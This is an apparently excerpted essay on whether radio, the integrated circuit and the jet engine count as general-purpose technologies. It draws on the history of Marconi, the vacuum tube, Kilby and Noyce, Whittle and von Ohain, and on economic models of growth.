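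Economists calculate the social saving as if people would have shipped just as much freight at the higher price, which overstates the direct saving. The social saving also leaves out whatever manufacturers invented because transport was cheap, as Rosenberg and Trajtenberg complained. An economist could imagine how the whole economy would have developed without railways, but the answer would depend mostly on the imagined history.

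### Models that require no slump

Crafts's figures also count against one of the best-known supposed slumps. In 1952 two economists proposed that British growth had faltered in the late nineteenth century because industry had finished adopting steam and electricity was not yet ready. In Crafts's figures, steam's contribution fell by only about 0.1 points after 1870, and in industry the contribution from installing more steam engines rose.

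Bekar and colleagues reply that such findings do not undermine the concept, because railways, iron steamships, biotechnology and the laser also spread without a clear slump and surge. They favour a 2011 model by two of them, Carlaw and Lipsey. In this model, several general-purpose technologies exist at once, nobody can predict how any of them will turn out, and some potential ones fail. In repeated simulations, the arrival of a new one had no consistent effect on national growth. The technologies' effects tended to cancel out, but a slump or surge appeared when several happened to be at the same stage or when one was unusually powerful, as electricity probably was.

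A technology can still be essential to growth in such a model. Suppose an economy has been growing by 2 percent a year, but growth would soon fall to 1 percent because its existing technologies are running out of uses. If a new general-purpose technology keeps growth at 2 percent, it accounts for half of later growth, even though the productivity record shows only a steady 2 percent. When Carlaw and Lipsey ran their model without new general-purpose technologies, growth eventually stopped.

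This is a good answer to anyone who wants to remove a technology from the list because it didn't produce a surge. The economists Cristiano Ristuccia and Solomos Solomou, for example, found only modest productivity gains from electricity and concluded that the whole theory was of doubtful use. The newer models also treat uncertainty more realistically, although at least one from 2003 still predicts a slump and a surge every time.

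If a general-purpose technology may bring a slump, a surge or neither, however, then the surge of the 1920s is not evidence for the theory either. Bekar and colleagues say that their model's predictions agree closely with the evidence, but a model that allows almost any growth record will agree with most of them. Its firmest prediction is that growth would die out without new general-purpose technologies, but nobody has observed an economy in which they stopped appearing.

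### Comparing industries and countries

Productivity data are more useful for narrower questions, such as whether the industries that adopted a technology most heavily also gained the most. Recessions and other economy-wide changes matter less in these comparisons because they affect heavy and light users alike. David and Wright's link between electrification and savings in capital is evidence of this kind. For information technology, Bekar and colleagues cite Fulvio Castellacci's 2010 finding that productivity growth rose in industries that made or used it heavily and slowed in those tied to older mass production. Heavy users may differ from other firms in other ways, so these comparisons do not prove that the technology caused the gain. But they can show that an expected link is missing, whereas a search for any pattern at all in national growth will almost always find one.

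The method works poorly for inventions with a small market, however radical they are. If an industry produces 1 percent of national output, its productivity must grow by 10 percent a year to add 0.1 percentage points to national growth. A new kind of engine could transform such an industry without showing up in the national figures.

Comparing countries helps to separate the effects of a technology from the effects of the conditions in which people used it. British manufacturers electrified later than American ones but had largely caught up by the end of the 1930s. As in the United States, the ratio of capital to output fell and productivity grew faster. The ratio fell in every British manufacturing group between 1924 and 1937, and total factor productivity in manufacturing grew by 1.9 percent a year, up from 0.6 percent before the First World War. That was still far below the American rate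 of the 1920s. David and Wright attribute part of the difference to schooling. American factories could hire high-school graduates who learned new routines easily, whereas in Britain apprenticeships were declining and no new form of technical education had replaced them.

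## Radio: a new technology, a new use or an application of electricity

The technical history of radio is more useful for classifying it than productivity records are, because it shows where engineers put existing apparatus to a new use and where they had to build something that worked in a new way. Productivity records are little help partly because American listeners paid nothing for a broadcast, so most of its value to them never appeared in national output.

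### From Hertz's laboratory to Marconi's telegraph

James Clerk Maxwell's theory of 1865 implied that electric and magnetic effects travel through space as waves at a finite speed. Heinrich Hertz tested this at Karlsruhe in the late 1880s, mostly with familiar equipment. Aitken's history of radio's origins, *Syntony and Spark* (1976), traces Hertz's transmitter to the Leyden jar, a glass jar coated inside and out with metal foil to store electric charge. Hertz in effect opened out the two layers of foil into two metal arms with a spark gap between them. His receiver was a loop of wire with a tiny gap, and a spark jumped across the gap when a wave arrived.

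Both Hertz's wavelengths and his way of measuring them were new. Earlier experiments with Leyden jars had produced waves about 30 kilometres long. Hertz's were between roughly 60 centimetres and 6 metres, short enough to study in a lecture room 15 metres long. He reflected them off a metal sheet, so that the outgoing and returning waves formed a stationary pattern. He then moved the loop about to find where the sparks were strongest. Neighbouring peaks are half a wavelength apart, so the distance between them gives the wavelength, and multiplying that by the frequency gives the speed.

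Hertz was testing a theory and had no plans for a telegraph. In 1894 the British physicist Oliver Lodge demonstrated signalling with Hertz's waves at Oxford. Rowlands (1994), in *Oliver Lodge and the Invention of Radio*, credits Lodge with the first system usable for radio communication. But Lodge saw little reason to struggle with wireless telegraphy when telegraphing by wire was so easy. In Russia, Alexander Popov built a receiver similar to Lodge's, mainly to detect approaching thunderstorms.

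Guglielmo Marconi, who began experimenting in the same year, wanted to send messages as far as possible. He took his spark gap from Augusto Righi, a physicist in Bologna and a family friend. His detector was an improved version of Édouard Branly's coherer, a glass tube of metal filings that conducts better when a radio wave reaches it and must then be tapped to reset it. The batteries, Morse keys and buzzers came from ordinary telegraphy.

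Marconi's main novelty was the transmitting antenna. He connected one side of the spark gap to a metal plate in the ground and the other to a wire running up a pole. With the top of the wire 2 metres up, he could receive signals 30 metres away. At 4 metres the range was 100 metres, and at 8 metres it was 400, so doubling the height roughly quadrupled the range. Marconi attributed the longer range to the height itself, but Aitken attributes it to wavelength. A taller antenna sends out longer waves, which follow the curve of the Earth, whereas waves as short as Hertz's usually go little further than the horizon.

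Marconi does not seem to have regarded the antenna as his main invention. His first patent application, in June 1896, had about 1,300 words, and nearly three quarters of them were about the coherer and its circuits. Only three sentences were about antennas.

### Levinthal's argument

*The Slow Pace of Rapid Technological Change* (Levinthal, 1998) uses the history of wireless to reconcile the gradual and sudden views of technical progress. Its argument borrows from evolutionary biology. When a few animals reach a new habitat, they still closely resemble the relatives they left behind. But different traits now help them survive, so their descendants diverge, and may do so quickly if food is plentiful.

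In technology, Levinthal uses "speciation" to mean applying an existing technique to a new use, where customers want different things and may have more money to spend on them. A new form of the technology may then develop, spread to other uses and replace the older techniques there. The technology does not have to change much when it is first applied to the new use, even if the eventual consequences are dramatic.

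Marconi's wireless telegraph and Righi's physics experiments started with nearly the same apparatus but developed in opposite directions because they had different purposes. Righi wanted to show that radio waves behave like light, so he worked with ever shorter waves and got down to about 10 centimetres. Marconi wanted to send signals over long distances, so he moved to longer waves. By the early 1920s the station at Carnarvon in Wales was using waves 14,000 metres long, about 140,000 times the length of Righi's. Resources mattered too, because navies and shipping companies would pay for equipment that no physics laboratory could have afforded.

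In 1894 Lodge had apparatus similar to Marconi's, and Alexander Muirhead, a friend in the telegraph business, told him that it had commercial potential. Lodge put it aside for several years. Levinthal identifies the decisive event but does not explain why Marconi brought it about and Lodge did not. Aitken attributes the difference largely to Marconi's sense of the market.

Ron Adner and Levinthal developed the argument for managers in *The Emergence of Emerging Technologies* (2002). They stressed that a technology can change abruptly in its commercial use even when its technical development is continuous. A firm that watches only for laboratory breakthroughs may therefore miss a threat from an existing technique applied in a new market. They also considered cases in which separate lines of technology merge.

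### Continuous waves

The move from telegraphy to speech fits Levinthal's argument less well, because the existing apparatus could not transmit speech. Each spark produced a burst of waves that died away. Such a burst is mathematically the sum of many steady waves of different frequencies, so a spark transmitter wasted power and interfered with other stations. This was tolerable for Morse code, but speech requires a steady wave whose strength can follow the voice, and the sparks added too much noise. According to Aitken (1985), in *The Continuous Wave*, the sequel to the earlier history, the many people who tried to send speech by spark "all failed."

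In 1900 the Canadian-born inventor Reginald Fessenden approached General Electric about a machine that would generate continuous waves directly. It was an alternator, similar in principle to those in power stations, but the one General Electric completed in 1908 generated current at 100,000 cycles a second rather than around 60. It produced 2 kilowatts, and ten years later the company installed a 200-kilowatt alternator. The main alternative was an electric arc that the Danish engineer Valdemar Poulsen patented in 1903, based on an earlier arc that could produce musical notes.

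A defender of Levinthal could say that both devices put existing electrical technology to a new use. This is a stretch for the alternator, since engineers had to raise its frequency more than a thousandfold before it could work in radio. The hope of sending speech did motivate the work. For telegraphy alone, continuous waves had only a debatable advantage over sparks, which were still improving. But people pursued this new use, sending speech, for years before they had apparatus capable of it.

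Aitken says the change from sparks to continuous waves was as radical in its time as the change from piston engines to jets. By 1925 continuous waves were standard. Alternators and arcs were already becoming obsolete, because the vacuum tube did the same job better.

### Where the vacuum tube came from

The vacuum tube grew out of a problem with the light bulb. In the early 1880s Thomas Edison noticed that his bulbs darkened with use, apparently because the hot filament gave off particles. He put a second piece of metal in the bulb and found that a current would flow to it across the empty space, but only if the metal had a positive charge. He patented the effect in 1884 as a way to measure and regulate electric current.

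John Ambrose Fleming studied such bulbs as a consultant to Edison's company in London and became Marconi's scientific adviser in 1899. He wanted a radio detector that would work with a meter, partly because he was going deaf and preferred watching a needle to listening for a signal. In October 1904 he took one of his old bulbs from a laboratory cupboard and connected it to a receiving circuit. Current could cross the bulb in only one direction, so the bulb turned the rapid alternations of a radio signal into a current that the meter could register. This is an unusually pure case of speciation, because the device he applied to radio was an unaltered experimental lamp.

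In late 1906 Lee de Forest, an American inventor, added a third electrode, a zigzag wire called the grid, between the filament and the metal plate. A small voltage on the grid could control a much larger current through the tube. For the next five years, however, his "audion" was used as just another detector. Audions cost $5 each, about half a skilled labourer's weekly wage, and each one behaved differently.

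The next important use was in telephone lines. The American telephone company AT&T had promised a coast-to-coast service in time for an exhibition in 1915, and it needed an amplifier to strengthen the signal. De Forest demonstrated his tube to the company in October 1912. It amplified faint sounds well, but at the power levels of a telephone line it distorted speech and glowed blue. The tube relied on traces of gas to carry the current. Harold Arnold, a young physicist at AT&T, saw at once that it needed a much better vacuum, so that electrons alone would carry the current, and a filament that gave off more electrons.

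General Electric reached a similar design by April 1913, also through a change of use. Ernst Alexanderson, who designed its alternators, visited John Hays Hammond, a customer who was trying to steer boats by radio. They discussed the tubes that Hammond's consultant had been using, and Alexanderson had one sent to the company's research laboratory. Irving Langmuir, who had been working there on light bulbs and X-ray tubes, suspected that the tube's vacuum was too poor.

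AT&T had its coast-to-coast line working by the end of 1914. In 1915 it used about 500 tubes in a single transmitter to send speech from Virginia to Paris and Honolulu. The tube had therefore moved from radio into telephony, changed to meet the demands of telephone engineers, and returned to radio to displace the alternator and the arc. Levinthal's theory also allows for this return.

### Was the tube only a response to new uses?

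The tube's grid is harder to explain by a change of use. De Forest added it while he was still trying to make a better detector, so the most important change to the device came without a move to a new market.

The tube can also generate radio waves. If some of an amplifier's output leaks back to its input, the amplifier can keep strengthening its own signal and produce a continuous wave. De Forest's group heard this in 1912 as a howl in their telephone amplifier and treated it as a fault. At about the same time, Fritz Lowenstein, Hammond's consultant, made a tube oscillate while working on radio-guided boats. Aitken names four others who made the same discovery around then. The discoverers were not all pursuing the same use, which suggests the discovery owed more to the device than to any particular market.

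The vacuum tube was itself a break by Dosi's criterion. It controlled a stream of electrons, whereas earlier transmitters used sparks, arcs or spinning machinery, and engineers spent decades improving it along a new path. Hong's *Wireless* also treats the tube's use as an amplifier and oscillator as the development that opened the way to practical radio transmission. Levinthal's argument explains why so much money and talent went into the tube after 1912, but it does not explain why the tube could amplify.

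The step to a high vacuum is harder to classify. It changed what carried the current, which sounds radical, but Arnold thought it was an obvious difference of degree and at first did not apply for a patent. Langmuir got one, but the American courts eventually disallowed it.

### Broadcasting and the short waves

Broadcasting is the best example of speciation in the history of radio. Companies had developed speech transmission for private conversations, as wireless telephone calls, and most people considered it a serious drawback that anyone with a receiver could listen in. When AT&T bought de Forest's remaining patent rights in 1917, it let him keep the right to make equipment for distributing "news and music", a right that probably seemed unimportant. General Electric helped set up the Radio Corporation of America (RCA) in 1919 to run long-distance telegraph services with its alternators.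 A year later, regular broadcasts began with tube equipment designed for other purposes.

The new use then changed the technology. Households needed a cheap receiver that anybody could tune, whereas an overseas telegraph station needed a few powerful transmitters and trained operators. Within a few years RCA was competing with many small firms to sell sets to families, and manufacturers were developing more specialised tubes.

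The discovery of long-distance short-wave transmission does not fit either side of the argument. Engineers had believed that only long waves could cross an ocean. Alexanderson compared radio waves to waves at sea, where ripples soon die out but great swells travel thousands of miles. In December 1921, American amateurs got signals across the Atlantic on much shorter waves, which had seemed to have little commercial value. An amateur could now do with 1 kilowatt what RCA and Marconi's company had been trying to do with 200 kilowatts.

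The amateurs discovered that the upper atmosphere sends short waves back to Earth far beyond the horizon. This was a fact about nature rather than a new use or a fundamentally new device. Aitken describes the radio spectrum as a natural resource that people discovered and then learned to exploit. On that view, the short waves were more a discovery than an invention. Marconi's early success had delayed the discovery, because it led engineers to seek greater range through larger antennas, longer waves and more power.

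### Radar and mobile telephones

Radar began in February 1935, when British researchers used a BBC short-wave broadcasting transmitter at Daventry to detect a bomber from the waves it reflected. The principle of reflection went back to Hertz. But the military wanted radar sets small enough for an aircraft and sharp enough to pick out a small target, which required powerful waves only a few centimetres long that ordinary vacuum tubes could not produce. In 1940 John Randall and Harry Boot built a cavity magnetron that could produce them by making electrons circle past hollow chambers in a block of copper. The new use had led to a substantially new device, much as Levinthal would expect.

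Mobile telephony changed how radio equipment was arranged more than it changed the equipment itself. AT&T's first service for cars, in St Louis in 1946, covered the city from a central transmitter, so each channel could carry only one call at a time. A cellular network divides the city into small areas with a weak transmitter in each, so distant cells can use the same channel without interfering. With 70 channels, a single central transmitter can handle 70 calls at once. If the city has 70 cells and the channels are split among groups of seven neighbouring cells, each cell gets 10 channels and the city can handle 700 calls.

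Cellular telephony is mostly an architectural innovation in Henderson and Clark's terms, though it needed one difficult addition, equipment that could pass a call from cell to cell as the caller moved. The first commercial cellular network for car telephones opened in Tokyo in 1979, more than thirty years after engineers at Bell Laboratories proposed the idea.

### Is radio just an application of electricity?

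AI Impacts and Sempere disagree about whether radio produced a jump in performance, but the answer does not determine whether radio is a general-purpose technology. Most writers treat it as an application of one. Bekar and colleagues describe radios as devices powered by electricity, and Bresnahan and Trajtenberg place makers of portable radios in an application sector of semiconductors. Langlois calls the vacuum tube, rather than radio, a general-purpose technology. Van der Kooij comes closer to including radio, arguing in a study of Samuel Morse, Alexander Graham Bell and Marconi that the telegraph, the telephone and wireless played an essential part in the rise of a general-purpose technology.

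Radio's dependence on electricity is a weak reason for not counting it as a general-purpose technology. Computers depend on electricity just as much, and Bekar and colleagues count the computer as a separate general-purpose technology. They also use "electricity" to mean generating and distributing current, and someone could know everything about that without knowing how to send a message to a ship.

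The vacuum tube is a stronger candidate for the fundamental innovation. It made long-distance telephone calls, talking pictures and early electronic computers possible, none of which needed radio waves. A historian who credits radio with those inventions is therefore arguing for the importance of the tube. But radio did not depend entirely on the tube, since ships sent distress calls with spark transmitters before tubes could amplify signals, and transistors later replaced tubes in most receivers.

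The positive case for radio starts with a generic function, signalling without wires. This function is as simple as rotary motion and has proved useful for jobs that do not look like signalling. A satellite navigation receiver calculates its position from the time that signals take to arrive from several satellites. Radar similarly measures distance from the time an echo takes to return. An echo that returns after a millionth of a second has come from about 150 metres away, because the wave travels about 300 metres there and back in that time.

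Radio also kept improving, and its users developed inventions that relied on it. Airlines and governments developed air traffic control, and manufacturers of farm machinery developed tractors that steer themselves using radio signals from satellites. These examples illustrate innovational complementarity but do not measure it. Rosenberg and Trajtenberg also had difficulty measuring it for steam.

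### Applying the six characteristics

Radio clearly developed alongside supporting technologies, which is the first of Bekar and colleagues' six characteristics. Better tubes let engineers explore shorter waves, and the difficulty of making tubes work at very short wavelengths later encouraged the search for a transistor.

Radio also clearly meets the second criterion, making other inventions possible, since radar, satellite navigation and the mobile internet could not exist without it. The third criterion is transforming economic, social or political life. Broadcasting did this by bringing politicians' voices and advertisers' messages into the home, and mobile phones did it again. At least before mobile phones, radio had a less obvious effect than steam or electricity on where firms located and how they organised production.

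It is doubtful whether radio meets the fourth criterion, a lack of close substitutes, because the answer depends on whether the user is moving. Nothing else can replace radio for a ship in mid-ocean or an aircraft in cloud. Between two fixed points, a cable often works as well or better, as Lodge pointed out. Cable and the internet can also bring programmes into the home. If all radio disappeared, much of broadcasting and long-distance communication would survive, but mobile phones and satellite navigation would not. On balance, radio passes, but less easily than electricity does.

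The fifth, wide use across the economy, was missing at first. Aitken sums up the market before the First World War as "ships and lighthouses". By 1930 radio was also in millions of homes, but a textile mill or a steelworks had little reason to use it. Today delivery firms, shops, farms and factories depend on it through mobile phones, wireless networks and tracking tags. That is enough for the broad definition, but the narrow one requires many uses, and it is less clear that radio has them. Someone could say that all of radio's uses are forms of communication, although radar, which measures distance, is hard to describe that way.

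Radio easily meets the sixth criterion, that a technology starts crude and grows more complex. Marconi's operators worked much more slowly than cable telegraphers because the coherer had to be reset after each signal.

The case for including radio under the broad definition is therefore reasonable, but only from the late twentieth century. It is at least as strong as the case for the laser, which Bekar and colleagues accept.

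### Marconi's system, broadcasting or all radio waves

The verdict also depends on how much of this history counts as one technology.

| What counts as radio | Uses | Substitutes | General-purpose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marconi's spark telegraphy | Mainly ships and coastal stations | None for ships out of sight; cables on land | No |
| Broadcasting | News, entertainment and advertising | Newspapers and cinema at first; cable and the internet later | Probably not |
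| All signalling by radio | Ships, aircraft, broadcasting, navigation, radar and mobile data | None for most moving users | Yes, under the broad definition |
| All use of radio waves | All of these, plus cooking and medical scanning | Different for each use | Yes, perhaps even under the narrow definition |

Marconi's system was too specialised to qualify, although it started the development of radio. Broadcasting reached most households, but most firms used it only to advertise. A steelmaker, for example, had no new reason to do research when the broadcast signal improved.

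The classification in the last row is the broadest and the least convincing. Microwave ovens use the magnetron from radar to heat food, and MRI scanners use radio waves to make images of the body. Neither sends a message, so signalling is no longer the generic function, and the uses share little except a range of frequencies. That range has no natural upper limit. Light is the same kind of wave at a higher frequency, so anyone who counts all uses of radio waves as one technology needs a reason to exclude the electric lamp.

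Signalling by radio is the fairest choice. It leaves out the microwave oven and matches Bekar and colleagues' practice of treating a technology as a growing body of knowledge, in this case the knowledge of how to generate, send and detect radio signals. But radio signalling owes much of its present breadth to another candidate, the integrated circuit. The equipment for a car telephone in 1946 took up much of the boot. Radio could spread to almost every pocket and workplace only after engineers had put the necessary circuits on a few small chips.

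## The integrated circuit and the jet engine

The integrated circuit and the jet engine suggest that large breaks with earlier practice don't always lead to wide use, so the two need separate classifications. The jet engine gave aircraft a new way of producing thrust, but most industries never used it. The first integrated circuits contained only kinds of component that engineers already knew, yet the technology came to be used in cars, telephones and washing machines.

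### Circuits in one piece

By the late 1950s engineers could design machines with tens of thousands of transistors, but the machines were slow to build and unreliable. Workers had to connect the components by hand, and one bad joint could stop the whole machine. If each joint has a 99.999 percent chance of lasting a year, a machine with 100,000 joints has only about a 37 percent chance of getting through the year without a failure (0.99999^100,000 ≈ 0.37).

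Manufacturers made many transistors at once on a thin slice of semiconductor, called a wafer, and cut them apart, and then their customers wired them together again. Geoffrey Dummer, a British radar engineer, suggested in 1952 that electronic equipment could be a solid block with no connecting wires, but he never got one to work.

Jack Kilby took up the problem at Texas Instruments in the summer of 1958. He proposed making resistors and capacitors out of the same semiconductor as the transistors. A carbon resistor was better and cheaper than a semiconductor one, but using one material for all the components would let a manufacturer make them in one piece. On 12 September Kilby showed his colleagues a sliver of germanium about 11 millimetres long that held a complete circuit, and it produced a steady oscillation when he switched it on. But he had still connected the parts by hand with fine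 gold wires.

The solution to the wiring problem came from Fairchild Semiconductor, a young company in California, and began as an attempt to make better transistors. A transistor works at the boundaries between regions of silicon that contain different impurities. In earlier transistors these boundaries were exposed at the edges, where a speck of dust could ruin them. Jean Hoerni, a Swiss physicist at Fairchild, covered the wafer with a layer of silicon dioxide, a kind of glass, and left it in place. He added the impurities through small holes in the glass. They spread slightly sideways, so the boundaries met the surface under the glass, where dirt could not reach them. The finished transistor was flat, so engineers call this the planar process.

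In January 1959 Robert Noyce, one of Fairchild's founders, realised that the glass would also insulate. A strip of aluminium could run across it from one component to another and touch the silicon only through holes in the glass. Fairchild could print all the strips on a wafer at once, with the photographic methods it already used to open the holes. Noyce applied for a patent in July 1959, and a team at Fairchild had working circuits of this kind in 1960.

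### A new principle or a new way of making things

In *The structure of invention*, Arthur (2007) counts a technology as radically new only if it achieves its purpose by a new principle, the same test he uses in *The Nature of Technology*. New components or a new arrangement are not enough. He therefore classes James Watt's steam engine as an improvement on Thomas Newcomen's, because Watt added a separate condenser but kept the same principle. He adds that an improvement can matter more economically than a pure invention.

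The integrated circuit looks like a similar case. The transistors on Noyce's chip controlled current the same way separate ones did, and an engineer could have drawn the same circuit diagram for either. Kilby and Noyce had found a new way to make and connect known components.

But Arthur also argues that every part of a technology is itself a technology, with its own purpose and principle. Printing metal onto glass connects components by a different principle from soldering wires. On this view, the integrated circuit is an improvement as a circuit but a radical invention as a method of manufacture. Arthur accepts that such cases are often debatable.

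The new method also changed what engineers designed. Transistors had been among the most expensive parts of a circuit, so designers used as few as they could. On a chip, a transistor takes up less room than most resistors or capacitors, and adding one costs almost nothing until the chip becomes too large to make reliably. Designers therefore began to use transistors freely. This large change in practice developed over the following decade and was not yet visible in the circuits of 1958 to 1960.

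### Binary logic and standard parts

The argument that the integrated circuit has a wide range of uses rests on binary logic, in which every element of a circuit is in one of two states. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg argue that almost any machine works through a series of steps that turn an input into a result, and that binary circuits can perform most of these steps. When the integrated circuit appeared, people already saw accounting as a form of computing, and banks were among the first users of mainframe computers, but hardly anyone would have seen the mixing of fuel and air in a car engine that way.

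Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's best example is the clock. A mechanical clock slows the motion of its fastest wheel with a train of gears, which can be any size and have any number of teeth, so a gear made for one clock is seldom useful elsewhere. An electronic clock does the same job with a chain of flip-flops, circuits that each halve the rate of the pulses they receive. The quartz crystal in a typical watch vibrates 32,768 times a second, and fifteen flip-flops reduce that to one pulse a second. The flip-flops are all identical, and a computer can use the same kind.

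Binary logic often needs many more parts than the mechanism it replaces. It can still replace the mechanism only because standard parts can become very cheap. Chips become cheaper partly because manufacturers make them in batches and partly because, with practice, they spoil fewer. Suppose it costs $100 to process a wafer of 100 chips. If only 20 of them work, each good chip costs $5. If experience raises that number to 80, the cost falls to $1.25. If engineers then shrink the design so that 400 chips fit on the wafer, and the same share of them work, it falls to about 31 cents. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg doubt that gears could have become cheaper so quickly, even if makers had agreed on standard sizes.

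By their figures, a kilobit of memory (roughly a thousand binary digits) cost more than four dollars in the early 1970s and less than one cent around 1990. They put the price drop at a factor of 5,000 over fifteen years, or about 43 percent a year. At that rate, an electronic control that costs $1,000 when the mechanical version costs $20 becomes cheaper within seven years.

They are less careful about the number of components on a chip, which they say had doubled every year for over 25 years. Their own figures run from a handful in the early 1960s to a million in the early 1990s. Going from four to a million takes about 18 doublings, or one every twenty months. That is still extremely fast, and gave users a good reason to keep redesigning their products. Hospitals got CT scanners, which process millions of measurements in a few seconds to form an image. Banks wrote software to handle transactions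 and changed their procedures to suit it.

Military purchases supported the industry before most of these users could afford its circuits. According to figures the economist John Tilton published in 1971, the American military bought every integrated circuit made in the United States in 1962, at an average price of $50. By 1968 its share had fallen to 37 percent and the average price to $2.33. Many of the early circuits went into guidance computers for Minuteman missiles, and the civilian Apollo programme also bought large numbers. This fits Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's suggestion that a demanding buyer can get a general-purpose technology started. However, Texas Instruments and Fairchild developed the first circuits largely with their own money, not on commission from the military.

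Binary logic is only an approximate description of the integrated circuit. Relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors had all performed binary logic before 1958, and many chips also do other work, such as amplifying a radio signal or turning light into a picture. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg avoid most of this problem by treating binary logic as the function of electronics in general. The integrated circuit's own contribution was to make the hardware for that function, and several others, small and cheap enough to put almost anywhere.

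### Transistor, chip, microprocessor or computer

Bekar and colleagues classify the computer as a "general-purpose technology" and think it became one at some point between 1950 and 1990. They accept that people can argue about which invention was critical. The main candidates are the transistor (1947), the integrated circuit and the microprocessor (1971).

The transistor has the strongest claim to be indispensable, since chips consist mostly of transistors and nearly all modern electronics depend on them. Separate transistors made radios portable and computers smaller, but their uses were limited. A car maker in 1958, for example, could not have afforded to control an engine with thousands of them.

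The microprocessor solved a problem that the integrated circuit had created. As engineers put more components on a chip, each design became more specialised, so the advantage of standard parts began to disappear. A chip designed for a calculator was no use in a cash register. In 1969 Busicom, a Japanese company, asked Intel for a set of custom calculator chips. Intel's engineers proposed a simple processor that could follow different instructions for different jobs, and put it on a single chip with about 2,300 transistors. Other manufacturers could then buy the same chip and program it, which was much cheaper than designing their own.

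A microprocessor is the central part of a computer, so its success could support Bekar and colleagues' choice. Their choice also fits their view that no single device is the whole technology. A computer in 1945 was a very different machine from one in 1955, but both belonged to a growing body of knowledge about how to build and use such machines. It is hard to say where this body of knowledge ends. Defining a computer as something with a keyboard and a screen excludes most of the chips in cars and kitchens. If every product with a processor counts, the category is nearly as broad as the integrated circuit, although it still excludes the simple amplifier chip in a loudspeaker.

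Semiconductors fit Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's theory better than computers do, because the theory is about an input that many industries buy and then do research around, and makers of cars, telephones and medical scanners all buy chips directly. Computer makers are customers too in that account, though unusually important ones. A historian more interested in how offices and governments changed has good reason to prefer the computer, because clerks and officials reorganised their work around computers and seldom thought about chips. The integrated circuit is general-purpose if the unit is semiconductors, at least as the central part of that technology, but if the unit is the computer, it is an essential component of a general-purpose technology, much as the jet engine is an essential component of the modern airliner.

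Computers, however, depended more on the integrated circuit than aeroplanes did on the jet engine. Computers spread into small businesses, homes and household machines only after chips became cheap. Aeroplanes were already widely used before the jet. In 1957, the year before jet airliners began flying passengers across the Atlantic, airlines carried about as many people over it as ships did.

### Two ways of pushing air

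Propellers and jets both push an aircraft forward by pushing air backward. A piston engine burns fuel in short bursts inside its cylinders and turns a shaft, and the propeller on the shaft gives a large amount of air a gentle push. A turbojet burns fuel continuously. Its compressor squeezes the incoming air, fuel burns in the combustion chamber, and the hot gas rushes out through a turbine and a nozzle. The turbine takes just enough energy from the gas to drive the compressor, and the rest leaves as a fast jet. Embry-Riddle's *Turbojet Engines*, a chapter of a university textbook, attributes the thrust to the change in the momentum of the flow. If the small amount of added fuel is ignored, and the gas leaves the nozzle at the pressure of the surrounding air, this gives:

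thrust = *m* × (*v*<sub>out</sub> − *v*<sub>in</sub>)

Here *m* is the mass of air that passes through each second, *v*<sub>in</sub> is the speed of the aircraft, and *v*<sub>out</sub> is the speed at which the air leaves, relative to the aircraft.

When an aircraft is flying at 200 metres a second (about 450 mph), a jet engine that takes in 20 kilograms of air each second and expels it at 500 metres a second speeds the air up by 300 metres a second. This gives a thrust of 20 × 300, or 6,000 newtons. A propeller can produce the same thrust by speeding up 200 kilograms of air each second by only 30 metres a second. The propeller needs less power, about 1.3 megawatts compared with 2.1, because the jet leaves more energy in the air behind the aircraft.

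The propeller's advantage disappears at high speed. Its blades spin as they move forward with the aircraft, so their tips travel faster than the aircraft. If the tips spin at 270 metres a second on an aircraft flying at 200, they move through the air at about 336, roughly the speed of sound at sea level and well above it at high altitude. Virginia Tech's aeronautics textbook compares the losses on a blade near the speed of sound to the sharp rise in drag on a wing. It gives speed as the reason most airliners don't use propellers, even though a turbine driving a propeller is more efficient.

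The turbojet passes Arthur's test, but its principle was new only as a way of powering aircraft. Invention & Technology's *The Jet Plane Is Born* mentions experimental steamboats of the late eighteenth century that moved by shooting out water, and early gas turbines meant for factory floors. Turbochargers already used hot gas to compress the air entering an engine.

### Whittle and von Ohain

Aircraft designers in the 1920s knew that planes could fly faster in the thin air at high altitude. But piston engines could not get enough oxygen there, even with a supercharger to compress the air, and propellers had less air to push against. Frank Whittle, a young Royal Air Force officer, wanted a light engine that would work in thin air, preferably without a propeller. In 1929 he considered rockets, rotating nozzles, a turbine driving a propeller, and a piston engine driving a fan inside a duct.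 According to Arthur, all these ideas came from technology that people already used for something else.

Whittle then thought of replacing the piston engine in the ducted fan with a turbine. The idea soon seemed to him "very obvious and of extraordinary simplicity", and he applied for a patent in January 1930. Building the engine was much harder. It needed more compression than existing compressors could supply. The combustion chambers overheated and warped, soot blocked the tubes that vaporised the fuel, and the gas left the chambers at uneven temperatures.

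Hans von Ohain, a physicist at the University of Göttingen, wanted a steady flow of air and heat in place of the piston engine's separate bursts. He took his idea to Ernst Heinkel, an aircraft manufacturer willing to pay for it. Von Ohain and Whittle both had engines running on the ground in 1937. A Heinkel aircraft with von Ohain's engine flew in August 1939, and an aircraft with Whittle's engine flew in May 1941.

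Historians usually say that the two men worked independently, but this is disputed. *Thesis on the development of the jet engine*, an article from Britain's Institution of Mechanical Engineers, points out that Whittle's patent became public in April 1931 and was registered in Berlin that August, and that its details went to aeronautical firms and research centres. German engineers could therefore have read about the design, but this doesn't show that von Ohain took his from it. The popular story that British officials ignored Whittle is also doubtful. In *Making Jet Engines in World War II*, a book review published by the Royal Air Force, Russell credits the historian Andrew Nahum with showing that the Air Ministry gave Whittle significant support.

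### A failure that had not happened yet

Propeller aircraft were improving quickly when Whittle applied for his patent, and they kept improving for another fifteen years. In *The Origins of the Turbojet Revolution* (1980), the historian Edward Constant used the idea of a "presumptive anomaly" to explain why anyone tried to replace a system that was doing so well. A presumptive anomaly is a failure that engineers expect on scientific grounds while the technology still works. The term builds on Thomas Kuhn's account of science, in which an anomaly is an observation that the accepted theory cannot explain.

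*The hun is not always ahead of us in secret weapons*, a review by Budrass (2018), describes what the jet's inventors had to know. By 1930, research on airflow near and above the speed of sound suggested that propellers and conventional wings would become much less efficient at high speed. The inventors also had to understand that a turbojet would become more efficient as it went faster, because its forward motion helps to compress the incoming air. Few people in the engine industry had this knowledge of aerodynamics, and Constant used this to explain why the turbojet came from a handful of outsiders: Whittle, von Ohain and two other Germans, Helmut Schelp and Herbert Wagner.

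Budrass adds that in March 1938 the aircraft designer Willy Messerschmitt told the German Air Ministry that he did not need a planned 24-cylinder, 2,350-horsepower engine and would not use it in his fighters. He argued that the extra power would mostly waste fuel and materials unless someone could reduce the drag on wings near the speed of sound. German piston engines had not yet reached their limits, so his refusal is a good example of an expected failure affecting a decision. His argument applied only to fast aircraft, however, and German firms went on developing very large piston engines for bombers.

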